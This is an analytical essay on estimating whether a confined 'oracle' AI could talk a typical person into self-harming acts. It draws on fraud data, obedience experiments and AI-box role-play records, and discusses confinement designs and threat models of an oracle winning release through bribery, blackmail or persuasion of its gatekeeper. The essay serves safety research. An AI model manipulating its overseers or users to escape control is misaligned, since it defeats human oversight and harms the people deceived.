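# Could an Oracle AI Talk a Typical Person into Acting Against Their Interests? How to Estimate It

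## The question and its terms

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers typed questions. It controls no machines or bank accounts and has no internet connection, so it can affect the world only through people who read its answers and act on them. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes the oracle as superintelligent, meaning far beyond human ability. Such a system might also be far better than people at persuasion. The question is how likely it would be to talk a typical person into an act that harms that person, and how much of that likelihood would remain if an average human typed the answers instead.

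### Why confine an AI to answers

Researchers took up the idea of an oracle AI as a way around a harder problem. A superintelligent system could steer the future by flawed goals, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, observe that a general solution has proved much harder to find than people expected. Confinement is a more modest aim, since builders can limit what a system can do even if nobody can vouch for its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that restricting a system's contact with the world turns essentially any general AI into an oracle. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions the hope that researchers could ask an oracle, whose only influence on the world would be through its user, for help designing safe autonomous systems. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than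 an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

Some of that danger is an ordinary computer security problem, since a clever enough program may find a hole in its enclosure. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that engineers have closed every such hole and finds that a problem remains, because the oracle's answers can still affect the world. The system might gain more control through feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail, or through answers whose side effects eventually lead someone to release it. Better security doesn't remove this risk, because the risk comes from people reading the answers, and an oracle that nobody listens to is useless.

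Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the danger with a small formal model. The oracle picks one output from a set that contains many ordinary answers and one special answer, e. An ordinary answer ends the episode, while e leads to the oracle's release and earns the highest possible reward, so a system that maximises reward picks e. This conclusion depends on the assumption that e exists. They make the assumption deliberately, reasoning that a design that holds against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle will hold against a weaker one, and they concede that it is unclear how easily answers can manipulate people. The assumption is prudent in safety engineering, but an estimate of the probability cannot start from it, because it takes for granted that some string of words would move this person to do this act.

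The dispute predates the model. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". A transhuman is a mind that thinks faster and better than a human one. His opponents replied that they could not imagine anything even such a mind could say that would make them release it once they had resolved not to. He proposed to settle the matter by role-play, with himself as the AI, and in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported winning three of five games. He also remarks there that people who fail to think of a convincing argument have shown only that they have not found one yet. That seems right, and such a failure is poor evidence that no convincing argument exists, but it also gives no reason to believe that one does.

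### Five things to fix

Nobody can count how often one mind "takes over" another, because the phrase doesn't define an event. Estimating a probability requires specifying five things: the target, the act, the channel, the human comparator and the number of attempts. The claim itself specifies none of them, though Yudkowsky's rules settled several for his own games. The answer can range from near zero to near certainty depending on these choices.

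The target of persuasion in Yudkowsky's dispute was a gatekeeper, the person who can release a confined AI, and he had announced beforehand that he would refuse. A typical person here means someone drawn at random from the adult population, with no training in resisting persuasion and no particular weakness for it. An average success rate can still mislead. A rate of 10% might mean that each person has a one in ten chance of giving way, or that one person in ten always gives way and the other nine never do. The median person is at risk only in the first case, and a single round of conversations cannot distinguish the two cases.

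An estimate must account for how much the act harms the target. Handing a stranger $10 and signing over a house are both against the giver's interests, but the second does far more harm. The target must also act, not just change their mind. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, defines its subject as the alteration of users' beliefs. That definition is reasonable for a study of public opinion but too weak here, because a target who says "I agree" has not yet lost anything. Drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, the same analysis warns that people can appear persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour.

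By channel one might mean only "text", but a text-only channel still leaves a good deal open:

- how many minutes the conversation lasts, and how many words each side may send
- how fast the replies come
- whether the target is free to leave
- whether the target knows that the partner is an AI
- what the AI knows about the target beforehand

An AI that has read ten years of someone's email is in a different position to persuade them than one that meets them as a stranger, even if both communicate at the same speed. The strictest channels barely permit conversation. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists controls that include limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers and resetting it after every question so that it cannot influence a user over time.

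The choice of comparator determines how much of the result counts as a gain. Any persuader looks effective compared with silence, while a very good one may look ordinary next to a professional fraudster. The comparator here is an average human persuader, who must use the same channel as the AI so that the effect of the persuader isn't confused with the effect of the medium. *Artificial Influence* lists the lack of a body among AI's handicaps, because gesture and manner of speech help people decide whom to trust. A human persuader limited to text can't use those cues either, so the AI doesn't have this handicap in a text-only comparison.

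The last term is the number of attempts. If one conversation succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, a single conversation will almost certainly fail, but fifty conversations with fifty different people give a 64% chance that at least one person does the act. The formula doesn't apply to fifty conversations with the same person, because those attempts aren't independent, and someone who has already refused is more likely than a stranger to refuse the next time. A security officer with a large staff to protect may care most about the 64%, but the chance for a typical person is still 2%.

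Put together, these choices make an easy version of the question and a hard one.

| What to fix | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Someone picked for loneliness or debt | Someone who has resolved in advance to refuse |
| Act and cost | A small payment that looks like a purchase | A large loss that the target understands |
| Channel | Weeks of messages from a partner who passes for human and knows the target's history | Two hours of typing with a declared AI that knows nothing of the target |
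| Human comparator | An average person without preparation | An expert persuader |
| Attempts | Thousands of targets, one success enough | One conversation with one person |

In a comment on LessWrong, Hambrick gives a similar account of why the gatekeeper is hard to persuade. People have a long history of falling for scams and seductions, so no one needs to prove that words can lead someone to ruin. The gatekeeper's case is harder because the time is short, the channel is narrow and he is certain he has nothing to gain by giving in. Arguing from the history of fraud to the power of a text-only terminal applies evidence from one column of the table to a case in the other. A typical person who stands to lose something real in a single typed conversation falls between the columns, and closer to the right-hand one if the person also knows about the potential loss.

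### Against whose judgement

Someone has to judge whether an act is against the target's interests. An outside observer could do this, but the result would then depend on the observer's values. Observers could disagree, for example, about whether a large gift to a church is a loss. The target's own opinion after the conversation is a worse measure. Yudkowsky's imagined AI succeeds by making the gatekeeper want to open the box, and a target persuaded in this way will report that the act serves his interests, so the most complete persuasion would never be counted as harm.

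The workable standard is the target's own judgement before the conversation. An act is against their interests if, given a full description of it and its consequences, they would have said it would leave them worse off. An experimenter could in principle ask people this before the persuader begins, although asking may put them on their guard.

This standard counts some changes of mind that nobody would regret. For example, a woman might decide against an operation, and a doctor might then use sound evidence to convince her to have it. She would be doing something that her earlier self judged to be a loss. If the full description beforehand had included the doctor's evidence, she might have judged otherwise, in which case her decision wouldn't count. But if she only came to weigh pain against years of life differently, it still counts. That is tolerable when estimating how conversation can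 change what people do, but it would make the standard a poor guide to blame.

### Hidden cost and known cost

A person can act against their interests without knowing it, as when an investor puts money into a fraudulent fund expecting a profit. A person can also understand the loss and accept it, as when someone gives away their savings for a cause they cared nothing about a week earlier. In the first case, the persuader has to plant a false belief and keep the target from checking it. In the second, the target already knows the facts, so the persuader has to change what the target wants or wear down a refusal.

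Oracles are well placed to harm people without their noticing, because people consult them on matters they cannot work out for themselves. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a simple model of this. A chess player receives advice from a program that plays better than he does. The program may be trying to help him win or trying to make him lose. He knows the probability of each but not which adviser he has, and a hostile adviser is likely enough that he would do better to ignore all advice than to follow all of it. The player's interest is clearly to win, and a hostile adviser doesn't have to change his mind about that. It only has to suggest bad moves that look good to him, and the greater the gap in skill, the harder it should be for him to tell.

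Yudkowsky's claim is mostly about people who knowingly act against their interests. Under his rules, tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count, though he suggested a variant in which a disguised "Trojan Horse gift" would. But a gatekeeper may release the AI deliberately and still be wrong about what it will do next, and most real decisions involve some mix of knowledge and error. Even so, it should be clear whether an estimate covers people who are deceived about the harm or people who knowingly accept it, since a warning label or a second opinion might stop most of the deceptions but have little effect on a person whose wishes have changed.

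### Ability and willingness

Whether an AI could talk someone into acting against their interests is separate from whether it would try. For deliberate persuasion, the chance of harm is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an oracle tries in one conversation in ten, and one attempt in five succeeds, it causes harm in 2% of conversations. An experiment in which researchers instruct a system to persuade measures only the success rate of attempts.

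Of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two safety designs, the counterfactual oracle removes the motive to manipulate, and the low-bandwidth oracle limits the means. With the counterfactual oracle, nobody sees the answer on rare, randomly chosen occasions, and an automatic system later scores it against the facts. The reward is I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 on those hidden occasions and 0 on all others. When a person does read the answer, the reward is zero whatever the person then does, so persuasion earns nothing, though the system may be as eloquent as before. The low-bandwidth oracle may still have a motive to manipulate, but it can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. If they trust no message longer than 5 bits, the list has 32 entries. Two such oracles can together give 1,024 combinations of answers, and a combination may be dangerous even if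 each half is harmless, unless the operators can check each half separately.

Writers disagree about how much motive an oracle would have to influence people. The entry *Oracle AI* reports Yudkowsky's argument that every oracle will behave like an agent, because finding correct beliefs among countless wrong ones already means pursuing a goal, and more computing power would serve that goal. The entry also describes systems with no goals of their own, such as a predictor that only assigns probabilities to future data, and adds that even these could influence people through their predictions.

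A language model has already influenced someone without any motive to do so. *Artificial Influence* recounts how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose task was to test the language model LaMDA for discriminatory language, came to believe from its replies that it was sentient. Google had not intended this. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and he went public with it. One case can't give a rate, but it shows that multiplying the number of attempts by their success rate will miss the harm from unintended influence.

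### Measuring the effect

Some people would change their minds, or do the act, without any persuasion. Researchers can measure this with a control group, whose members have a conversation of the same length about something unrelated. If people who talk with a persuader move 12 points towards a view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the control group moves 3, the persuasive effect is 9 points. This is an average shift in opinion, so it does not mean that 9% of people changed sides, let alone that 9% would give something up for their new view.

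The natural measure for acts is the percentage of people who do them, and a percentage point is one unit on that scale. If an average human persuader gets 10% of targets to do something and an AI gets 20%, the AI's advantage is 10 percentage points. The AI's rate is also double the human's, and headline writers may report whichever figure sounds larger.

Odds express a probability p as the number of successes per failure, p/(1 − p). A 20% chance gives odds of 0.25, or one success for every four failures. The odds ratio is one persuader's odds divided by the other's. If the AI succeeds 20% of the time and the human 10%, their odds are 0.25 and about 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. The odds ratio is close to the plain ratio of probabilities when events are rare and much larger when they are common. It is safer than the plain ratio to apply to a different baseline rate because it never gives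 a probability above 100%.

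## How often people are talked into harming themselves without AI

Nobody has directly measured the baseline rate in an experiment. Average people would have to type to strangers and try to persuade them to do things the strangers had already called harmful, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve the versions involving severe harm. The available evidence comes from fraud, obedience experiments, political campaigns, hypnosis and religious recruitment. None of these matches a single typed conversation with a typical person, but some are still usable because we know whether they overestimate or underestimate the rate.

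### Fraud by message

Fraud is the nearest match, because a stranger talks the victim into a real loss that the victim would have refused if the stranger had described it honestly. Most crime records cover only the people who lost something, but the Australian Bureau of Statistics, in *Personal Fraud* (2023), also counted those who received an approach and ignored it. Of 20.4 million people aged 15 and over, 13.2 million had read, viewed or listened to a scam approach in the previous twelve months, and 552,000 of those 13.2 million (4.2%) had responded.

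This overstates how often an approach succeeds. One person may receive dozens of approaches in a year, so the rate per approach must be much lower. The bureau also counts clicking a link or asking for more information as a response, and many people who respond in these ways lose nothing.

Response rates also vary by type of scam. About 1.9% of people who received a phishing message, which asks for personal details under a false name, responded to one. For buying and selling scams, such as fake invoices and goods that don't exist, the share was 4.6%. A likely reason is that a fake sale looks like something people do every week. Fewer people respond to scams that usually ask for larger sums. *Personal Fraud* (2025) reports that 0.4% of all Australians responded to a financial advice scam within a year and 0.4% to an upfront payment scam, compared with 1.4% for buying and selling scams.

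More scam messages have not reliably produced more victims. Between 2020–21 and 2021–22, the share of Australians exposed to a scam rose from 55% to 65%, while the share who responded fell from 3.6% to 2.7%. The share who responded has stayed near that level since, and the latest figure is again 2.7% (*1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud*, 2026).

Britain's Office for National Statistics found in 2022 that 3% of people who received a suspected phishing message replied or clicked on a link, according to Computer Weekly's *Fraudsters adapt phishing scams to exploit cost-of-living crisis*. Tech Monitor reported from the same survey that about 11% of those who responded gave up personal information. Together, these figures imply that about one recipient in 300 did so. The share who lose money may be smaller, because this estimate counts disclosures, not payments.

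The one-in-300 figure doesn't measure how well an average person resists a determined talker. Sending a message takes a fraudster almost no time or money, but working on a person who replies takes hours. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that an implausible story drives off sceptics who would waste those hours and leaves the few people most likely to pay. If Herley is right, some fraudsters choose a low response rate, and their results don't show what would have happened had they spent two hours on a person picked at random.

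### Why loss totals give no rate

American consumers sent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Losses reported to the FBI's separate complaint centre for internet crime rose 26% that year to $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting Scams Report* puts Australians' reported losses at A$2.18 billion.

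The rate is the number of people who paid divided by the number whom someone tried to persuade. These totals include neither number. They add up money, so a few large losses can outweigh many small ones. The Australian total averages about A$4,500 per report, but the median loss among people who reported to the government's Scamwatch service was A$400. Many victims also never report their losses. The FTC has estimated that the full cost to American consumers in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is roughly fifteen times what consumers reported for that year.

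The complaint figures, however, give a rough lower bound on the rate of severe losses. The FBI's IC3 lists $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud in 2025, and Help Net Security reports 72,984 such complaints, or about $118,000 per complaint. The United States has some 270 million adults, so about 3 in 10,000 reported such a fraud in one year. If unreported cases were fifteen times as common, by analogy with the money lost, the share would be about 0.4%. The analogy is loose, since small losses may go unreported more often than large ones. Some of these frauds also run for weeks or months, with false websites and invented profits, advantages that an oracle in a single conversation lacks.

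### Obedience to an experimenter

Fraud victims don't realize they are harming themselves, but participants in the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 believed they were knowingly hurting someone else. A participant acting as teacher read word pairs to a learner in another room and gave him increasingly strong electric shocks for his mistakes, using thirty switches that went from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. *The Perils of Obedience* describes how the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts, screamed at 285 and soon afterwards fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the room told him to go on.

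In the version Milgram used as the standard for his later comparisons, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. When he had the experimenter leave after the first instructions and give orders by telephone, 9 of 40 (22.5%) did. Some of the others gave weak shocks while telling the experimenter they were raising the voltage, and someone at a keyboard could lie just as easily.

The telephone version is the closest of Milgram's conditions to a text-only channel, but it had only 40 participants, so the true rate of full obedience could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. In another version, the experimenter left recorded instructions behind, and 15 of 40 participants obeyed to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reanalysed 21 of the conditions, covering 740 people, and treated these two as the same kind of situation. Across the two, 30% of participants obeyed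 to the end, compared with 43.6% across all 21 conditions.

A rate of 30% is a hundred times the British phishing figure, and most of the difference probably comes from the situation. Participants had volunteered, met the experimenter in person and accepted a role in his study. The orders also mattered a great deal. When participants could choose the voltage, one of 40 chose the highest. When two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue, only four of 40 obeyed to the end. An average person typing to a stranger lacks the laboratory setting and the authority to give orders.

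Milgram's participants were also told to harm someone else, not themselves. When he asked those in the standard version how strong a sample shock they would accept, 19 of the 26 who had gone to 450 volts were unwilling to take the shock they had just given. People who will hurt a stranger on command may therefore still refuse to hurt themselves. Haslam and colleagues add that many participants seem to have doubted whether the set-up was real, and that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press them to continue. Doubt would make the acts easier to carry out than they look, and extra pressure would make the orders stronger than the published method suggests.

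This kind of obedience has persisted since the 1960s. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people in Poland (90%) pressed all ten switches in the usual role. That rate can't be compared with Milgram's 65%, because the Polish scale stopped at 150 volts, where Milgram's learner first demanded his release.

The forecasts Milgram collected beforehand may be his most useful result for estimating a baseline rate. Psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to go up to the highest shock. In the first version where participants could hear the learner, 62.5% did, which Haslam and colleagues put at some 500 times the forecast.

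### Political campaigns

Studies of political persuasion have much larger samples, and campaigns employ professionals to do the persuading. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck describe 59 experiments they ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They showed 49 advertisements to samples drawn from 34,000 people, with control groups who saw something unrelated. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. Voting intentions moved by less than one percentage point.

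A small average effect could hide a minority who are easily swayed. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, in contested and safe states, and early and late in the campaign. Their comparisons cannot rule out easily swayed people scattered across these groups, but they are evidence against a large group of such people that a campaign could identify by party or place.

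*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) gives an even lower figure. Its best estimate, from 49 field experiments on campaign contact, including visits to voters' homes, is that contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also did better when they put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters.

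Voters already have a firm view, a party label to guide them and a rival campaign telling them the opposite. These explain the results better than any personal loss from changing one's vote, which is almost zero. Most people are at least as firm about keeping their savings as about a presidential candidate. But a person in a private conversation hears no rival campaign, and the persuader can answer objections, which a thirty-second advertisement cannot do. The campaign studies are good evidence that a brief message rarely overturns a settled preference, but weaker evidence about the effect of two hours of talk on a matter the target has never considered.

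### Hypnosis and religious recruitment

*Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965) reports an experiment on whether hypnosis can make people endanger themselves or others. The experimenters told six deeply hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare fingers and throw acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to prevent injury. Five of the six did all three. All six people who had been asked only to pretend to be hypnotised did the same, so hypnosis did not explain the obedience. Participants said afterwards that they had trusted the experimenters to keep everyone safe.

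Two of those acts would have injured the participants themselves, so the study is closer to the present question than Milgram's. But people who are sure that the acid cannot hurt them are relying on a laboratory's reputation rather than accepting a loss, and an anonymous person at a keyboard has no such reputation.

Groups that openly demand much of their members' time, money and obedience do persuade some people to join. In the 1970s, many parents and journalists believed that the Unification Church, a new religion founded in Korea, recruited by brainwashing. *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), by the sociologist Eileen Barker, found that of about 1,000 people who went to the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979, around 90% had no further involvement, and fewer than 4% were members two years later. If the workshops had overpowered people's will, far more would have stayed.

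Even the 4% is too high for a typical person. Everyone at a workshop had accepted an invitation, while many others the recruiters approached had walked on. People then chose at each later step whether to stay. Some had been looking for a religious community before they met a recruiter, so joining may not have been against their interests as they had judged them beforehand. The church also had days of shared meals and company to persuade people, so a persuader limited to one typed conversation should do much worse.

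### Whether people guard against costly messages

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier explains low rates like these by arguing that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. He reasons that if listeners had usually lost by believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have died out. He concludes that people must have ways of sorting messages, which he calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests.

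To explain why so many people nevertheless believe absurd things, Mercier argues that the absurd beliefs that spread most widely mostly have few consequences for those who hold them. In 2016, for example, a rumour spread that a child abuse ring was operating in a Washington pizzeria. Many people professed to believe it, but hardly any acted as they would have if children they knew were in danger. The man who arrived with a rifle was a rare exception. On Mercier's account, people become more vigilant as the stakes rise, so a persuader who can win agreement when little is at risk will still fail when the listener has something to lose.

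Fraud is the obvious counterexample, even though few people respond to scams. The FTC reports that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in the name of a bank. The fraudster then persuades the victim to move money to "protect" it, and often the only limit on the loss is how much money the victim has available. A careless person might ignore the alert, but the victim acts because the stakes seem high. The fraudster exploits this caution by inventing a danger and posing as someone who can help. Vigilance therefore helps only to the extent that people can tell a trustworthy source from an impostor.

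Milgram's experiments pose another problem for Mercier's theory, which is mainly about belief. Some participants who obeyed were convinced that what they were doing was wrong, and said so, but could not bring themselves to defy the experimenter to his face. A persuader who relies on embarrassment or fatigue can get around the checks Mercier describes without changing anyone's mind.

These objections narrow Mercier's claim but don't refute it. Most people refuse most requests from strangers that would leave them worse off, and the most damaging frauds hide the loss or invoke someone else's authority. We should expect a typical person to be vigilant when they understand the loss and owe the persuader nothing.

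### Baseline rates for cheap, moderate and severe acts

No study has measured the ranges below, so they are judgements. They assume one typed conversation of up to two hours between strangers, with an average human persuader who is free to lie. The target is a typical adult who has agreed to talk and may leave at any time.

| Cost of the act | Example | Baseline rate (judgement) | Nearest evidence |
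|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Giving a stranger $10 | 3% to 20% | 4.2% of Australians exposed to scams responded within a year |
| Moderate | Paying several hundred dollars, or disclosing a bank password | 0.2% to 3% | About one in 300 recipients of suspected phishing gave up personal information |
| Severe | Handing over most of one's savings | 0.005% to 0.3% | About 3 in 10,000 American adults reported an investment fraud within a year |

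The ranges adjust the evidence beside them in two ways. The first adjustment raises the rate, especially for minor acts, because a person who has agreed to talk will hear the whole case, whereas most recipients of a scam message delete it. The second lowers the rate, especially for severe acts, because an average persuader lacks a professional's practice, false websites and weeks of contact.

All three ranges assume the persuader may hide the loss from the target. If the target fully understands it, the estimates for moderate and severe acts belong at the bottom of their ranges or below. The estimate for a cheap act changes less, since people knowingly give $10 to strangers. However, if the target believed that the person typing was entitled to give orders, the severe range could be far too low, because Milgram's telephone result would be the closer precedent. The top of that range is already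 60 times the bottom, but the psychiatrists' prediction was off by a factor of 500.

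## AI-box games and a public persuasion wager

In the AI-box game, two people type to each other for at least two hours. One plays an AI confined to a computer, the other plays its gatekeeper, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out. Unlike most fraud victims, the gatekeeper knows in advance exactly what the persuader will ask for, and has usually resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky devised the game to test his claim about what a superhuman mind could do through text. Both players are human, so the results are evidence of how far a determined human persuader can get. An AI that was far better at persuasion would presumably get further.

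### The rules

For the first two games, the players agreed only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed the ones for the persuader. The persuader may lie, threaten and promise anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The only real stake is a sum that the persuader pays if the gatekeeper does not release the AI. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and by choice. A smaller concession, such as a limited internet connection, does not count as a win, even if a real AI could use it to escape.

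The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for a bad reason or no reason, and may drop out of character to do so, but may not leave. The gatekeeper also can't stall by demanding things the persuader has no way of acting out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the persuader can announce one, and it then exists within the story. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends during the game, and has both the power and the right to release the AI acting alone.

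Some of these conditions make a gatekeeper harder to persuade than a typical person, who hasn't rehearsed a refusal and whom a persuader is free to deceive about what they are being asked to do. Others make a gatekeeper easier to persuade. In an ordinary conversation, a typical person can close the window after ten minutes, as most people do when a stranger wants something from them.

### The record

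Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, and both let him out. Other people then offered to play him for thousands of dollars. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped, and wrote in 2008 that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

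The pseudonymous LessWrong member Tuxedage published more about the conditions of his games. He lost his first game as the AI and won his second, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. He then played the two highest bidders among many challengers and lost to both.

| Persuader and date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | $10 at stake | AI released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | $20 at stake | AI released |
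| Yudkowsky, three games by 2008 | Thousands of dollars at stake | One release, two refusals |
| Tuxedage, January 2013 | His first game as the AI | Refused |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Gatekeeper paid $20 to play and $40 more on losing | AI released |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | $300 to play, $450 more if the AI won ($750 in all); 2.5 hours, about 13,000 words | Refused |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | Same money; 5 hours, 17,000 words | Refused |
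| Ra, 2024 | No money; about 4 hours | AI released |

In the first of the two September games, the players changed the usual rules to let the gatekeeper, Alexei, decide what was true in the story, because he feared that the persuader would win by inventing convenient facts. Alexei also had to leave when the time was up. Tuxedage, the persuader, believed he might have won with more time, but he declined to blame the changed rule for his defeat.

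By the end of 2013, Tuxedage put his record at three wins and three losses. That total may include a game he won as gatekeeper, in which case he won two of his five games as the AI.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game between two people who live together, played by text from separate rooms. Datawitch, the gatekeeper, had been certain of winning against anyone of roughly equal ability and hadn't prepared, but gave in after well over two hours. The persuader, Ra, knew Datawitch well. Datawitch points out that an AI with access to someone's private messages would have the same advantage, but a stranger limited to one conversation would not.

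Other persuaders have reported defeats. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss after 2 hours and 20 minutes, and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* reports another. Tuxedage wrote in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he and Yudkowsky were the only winning persuaders he knew of among a great many games. He later corrected this to add a third.

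### What three wins in five can tell us

Yudkowsky won three of five games, or 60%, but five games are too few to estimate his win rate precisely. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. If his true chance of winning each game were 15%, he would still win at least three of five about one time in forty, and if it were 95%, he would win three or fewer about as rarely.

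Even this wide interval depends on assumptions that the games don't meet. It requires the five games to be repetitions of the same trial, but the stakes rose from $10 to thousands of dollars. It also requires the number of games to be fixed in advance, but Yudkowsky stopped because he was losing. Stopping after a bad run tends to make a persuader's record slightly worse than his ability, so the interval may underestimate Yudkowsky's.

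The missing games matter more, because Yudkowsky's rules page lists only the first two games, both of which he won. Years later he mentioned the other three, explaining that he had never got around to adding them. Anyone who relied on the page would have credited him with two wins out of two, and at least one reader who wanted to bet against him knew only about the wins.

Gatekeepers have even less reason to publish, since everyone expects them to refuse. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Two more readers mentioned games they had won. Suppose persuaders win 5% of games, and players report all of those wins but only one in ten of the persuaders' losses. A hundred games would then produce five reported wins and nine or ten reported losses, so the published success rate would be about a third. Nobody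 knows the real reporting rates, but modest bias could make a rare event look common.

The players are also far from a random sample. Yudkowsky said he would play only people who proposed confinement as a safety measure and could not imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them. He relaxed this rule for the high-stakes games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced that they could not be persuaded. Alexei and the other $300 gatekeeper paid to have someone try to persuade them.

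It isn't obvious whether such people are easier or harder to persuade than average. They had firmly decided to refuse, which should help them resist, but some LessWrong readers suspect that their community takes clever arguments too seriously and that most people would ignore them. Yudkowsky expected people who hadn't proposed the bet to be harder to beat, since they would lack the background to play the part and be less willing to lose the money. If he is right, a typical person would resist better than the volunteers did in this particular game.

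Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that a reader who saw a winning argument would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that", without considering that the persuader might have used a different argument on them. This is a fair point about readers, but without a transcript outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or had another motive, such as publicising the danger of AI. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few questions about such motives. Tuxedage did something similar by having an earlier gatekeeper read the log of his game against SoundLogic and confirm the result. That check makes an invented result less likely, but a reader may not be able to tell from a log why someone gave in.

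I think outright fraud is unlikely in Yudkowsky's case, because someone who had arranged his wins would have had little reason to then lose two games for large sums. The losses make the wins more believable but also less impressive. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and I think that is about right.

### Whether the gatekeeper had anything to lose

Every gatekeeper knows that releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody, so before the game, the only material loss they expect is the money at stake. The stakes are therefore the most useful part of the record for estimating how often people can be talked into acting against their interests.

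The gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game has said that they intended to be indifferent to the money because they wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. They thought Yudkowsky could not have beaten anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that the win had made him overconfident. Yudkowsky then accepted two more high-stakes games and lost both. The gatekeeper still supported confining AI after letting one out in the game, so losing did not lastingly change their mind about the policy.

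The results fit this explanation. In the games that Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played for known sums, the persuader won all three with $40 or less at stake and one of the five with $450 or more. That one win was against the gatekeeper who had decided not to care. If stakes made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. This is suggestive at most, since the high-stakes gatekeepers may have differed in other ways, and some of the reported losses may have come in games with little or no money at stake, which would weaken the pattern.

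A bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse whatever the merits of the argument. One objection is that this makes the game less realistic, because a real gatekeeper who became convinced that release was right would have no reason to hold back. On this view, the best test is a game without stakes, provided the gatekeeper can really imagine being in the situation. But a real gatekeeper would also have outside reasons to refuse, including their job and the fear of catastrophe. The objection is even weaker when a typical person is asked to act against their interests, because the persuader has to overcome the person's reluctance to lose something, and a game without stakes removes that reluctance.

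Even the money may overstate what gatekeepers lost. Any winnings from Tuxedage's September games were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work, so a losing gatekeeper would have been donating to AI safety research. Alexei said afterwards that the $300 fee was well worth paying. An unpleasant game doesn't by itself mean that the person who paid for it lost out.

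Some readers of Datawitch's account proposed a much tougher test. One offered to act as gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against a persuader's $1,000, and another offered similar odds. At those odds, a persuader would profit on average if their chance of winning were above one in eleven, about 9%. If nobody accepted, that would not prove that nobody had such a chance, because most people can't comfortably risk $1,000 on a bet they expect to lose ten times in eleven.

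SoundLogic's case also raises the question of how long persuasion lasts. After releasing the AI, SoundLogic said it was too early to tell how the decision would look in a week. After more thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by it, but didn't regard it as a momentary lapse either, because the conviction had lasted quite a while. Many harmful acts, such as a bank transfer, take only minutes and can't be undone, so a persuader doesn't need the target to remain convinced.

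### How the players rated the persuader

Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper both beat Tuxedage, yet came away with a higher opinion of his persuasiveness. Before their games, Alexei gave him a 2% chance of winning, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave him less than 1%. Afterwards, they put Tuxedage's chance of beating an average person at 80% and 90% respectively.

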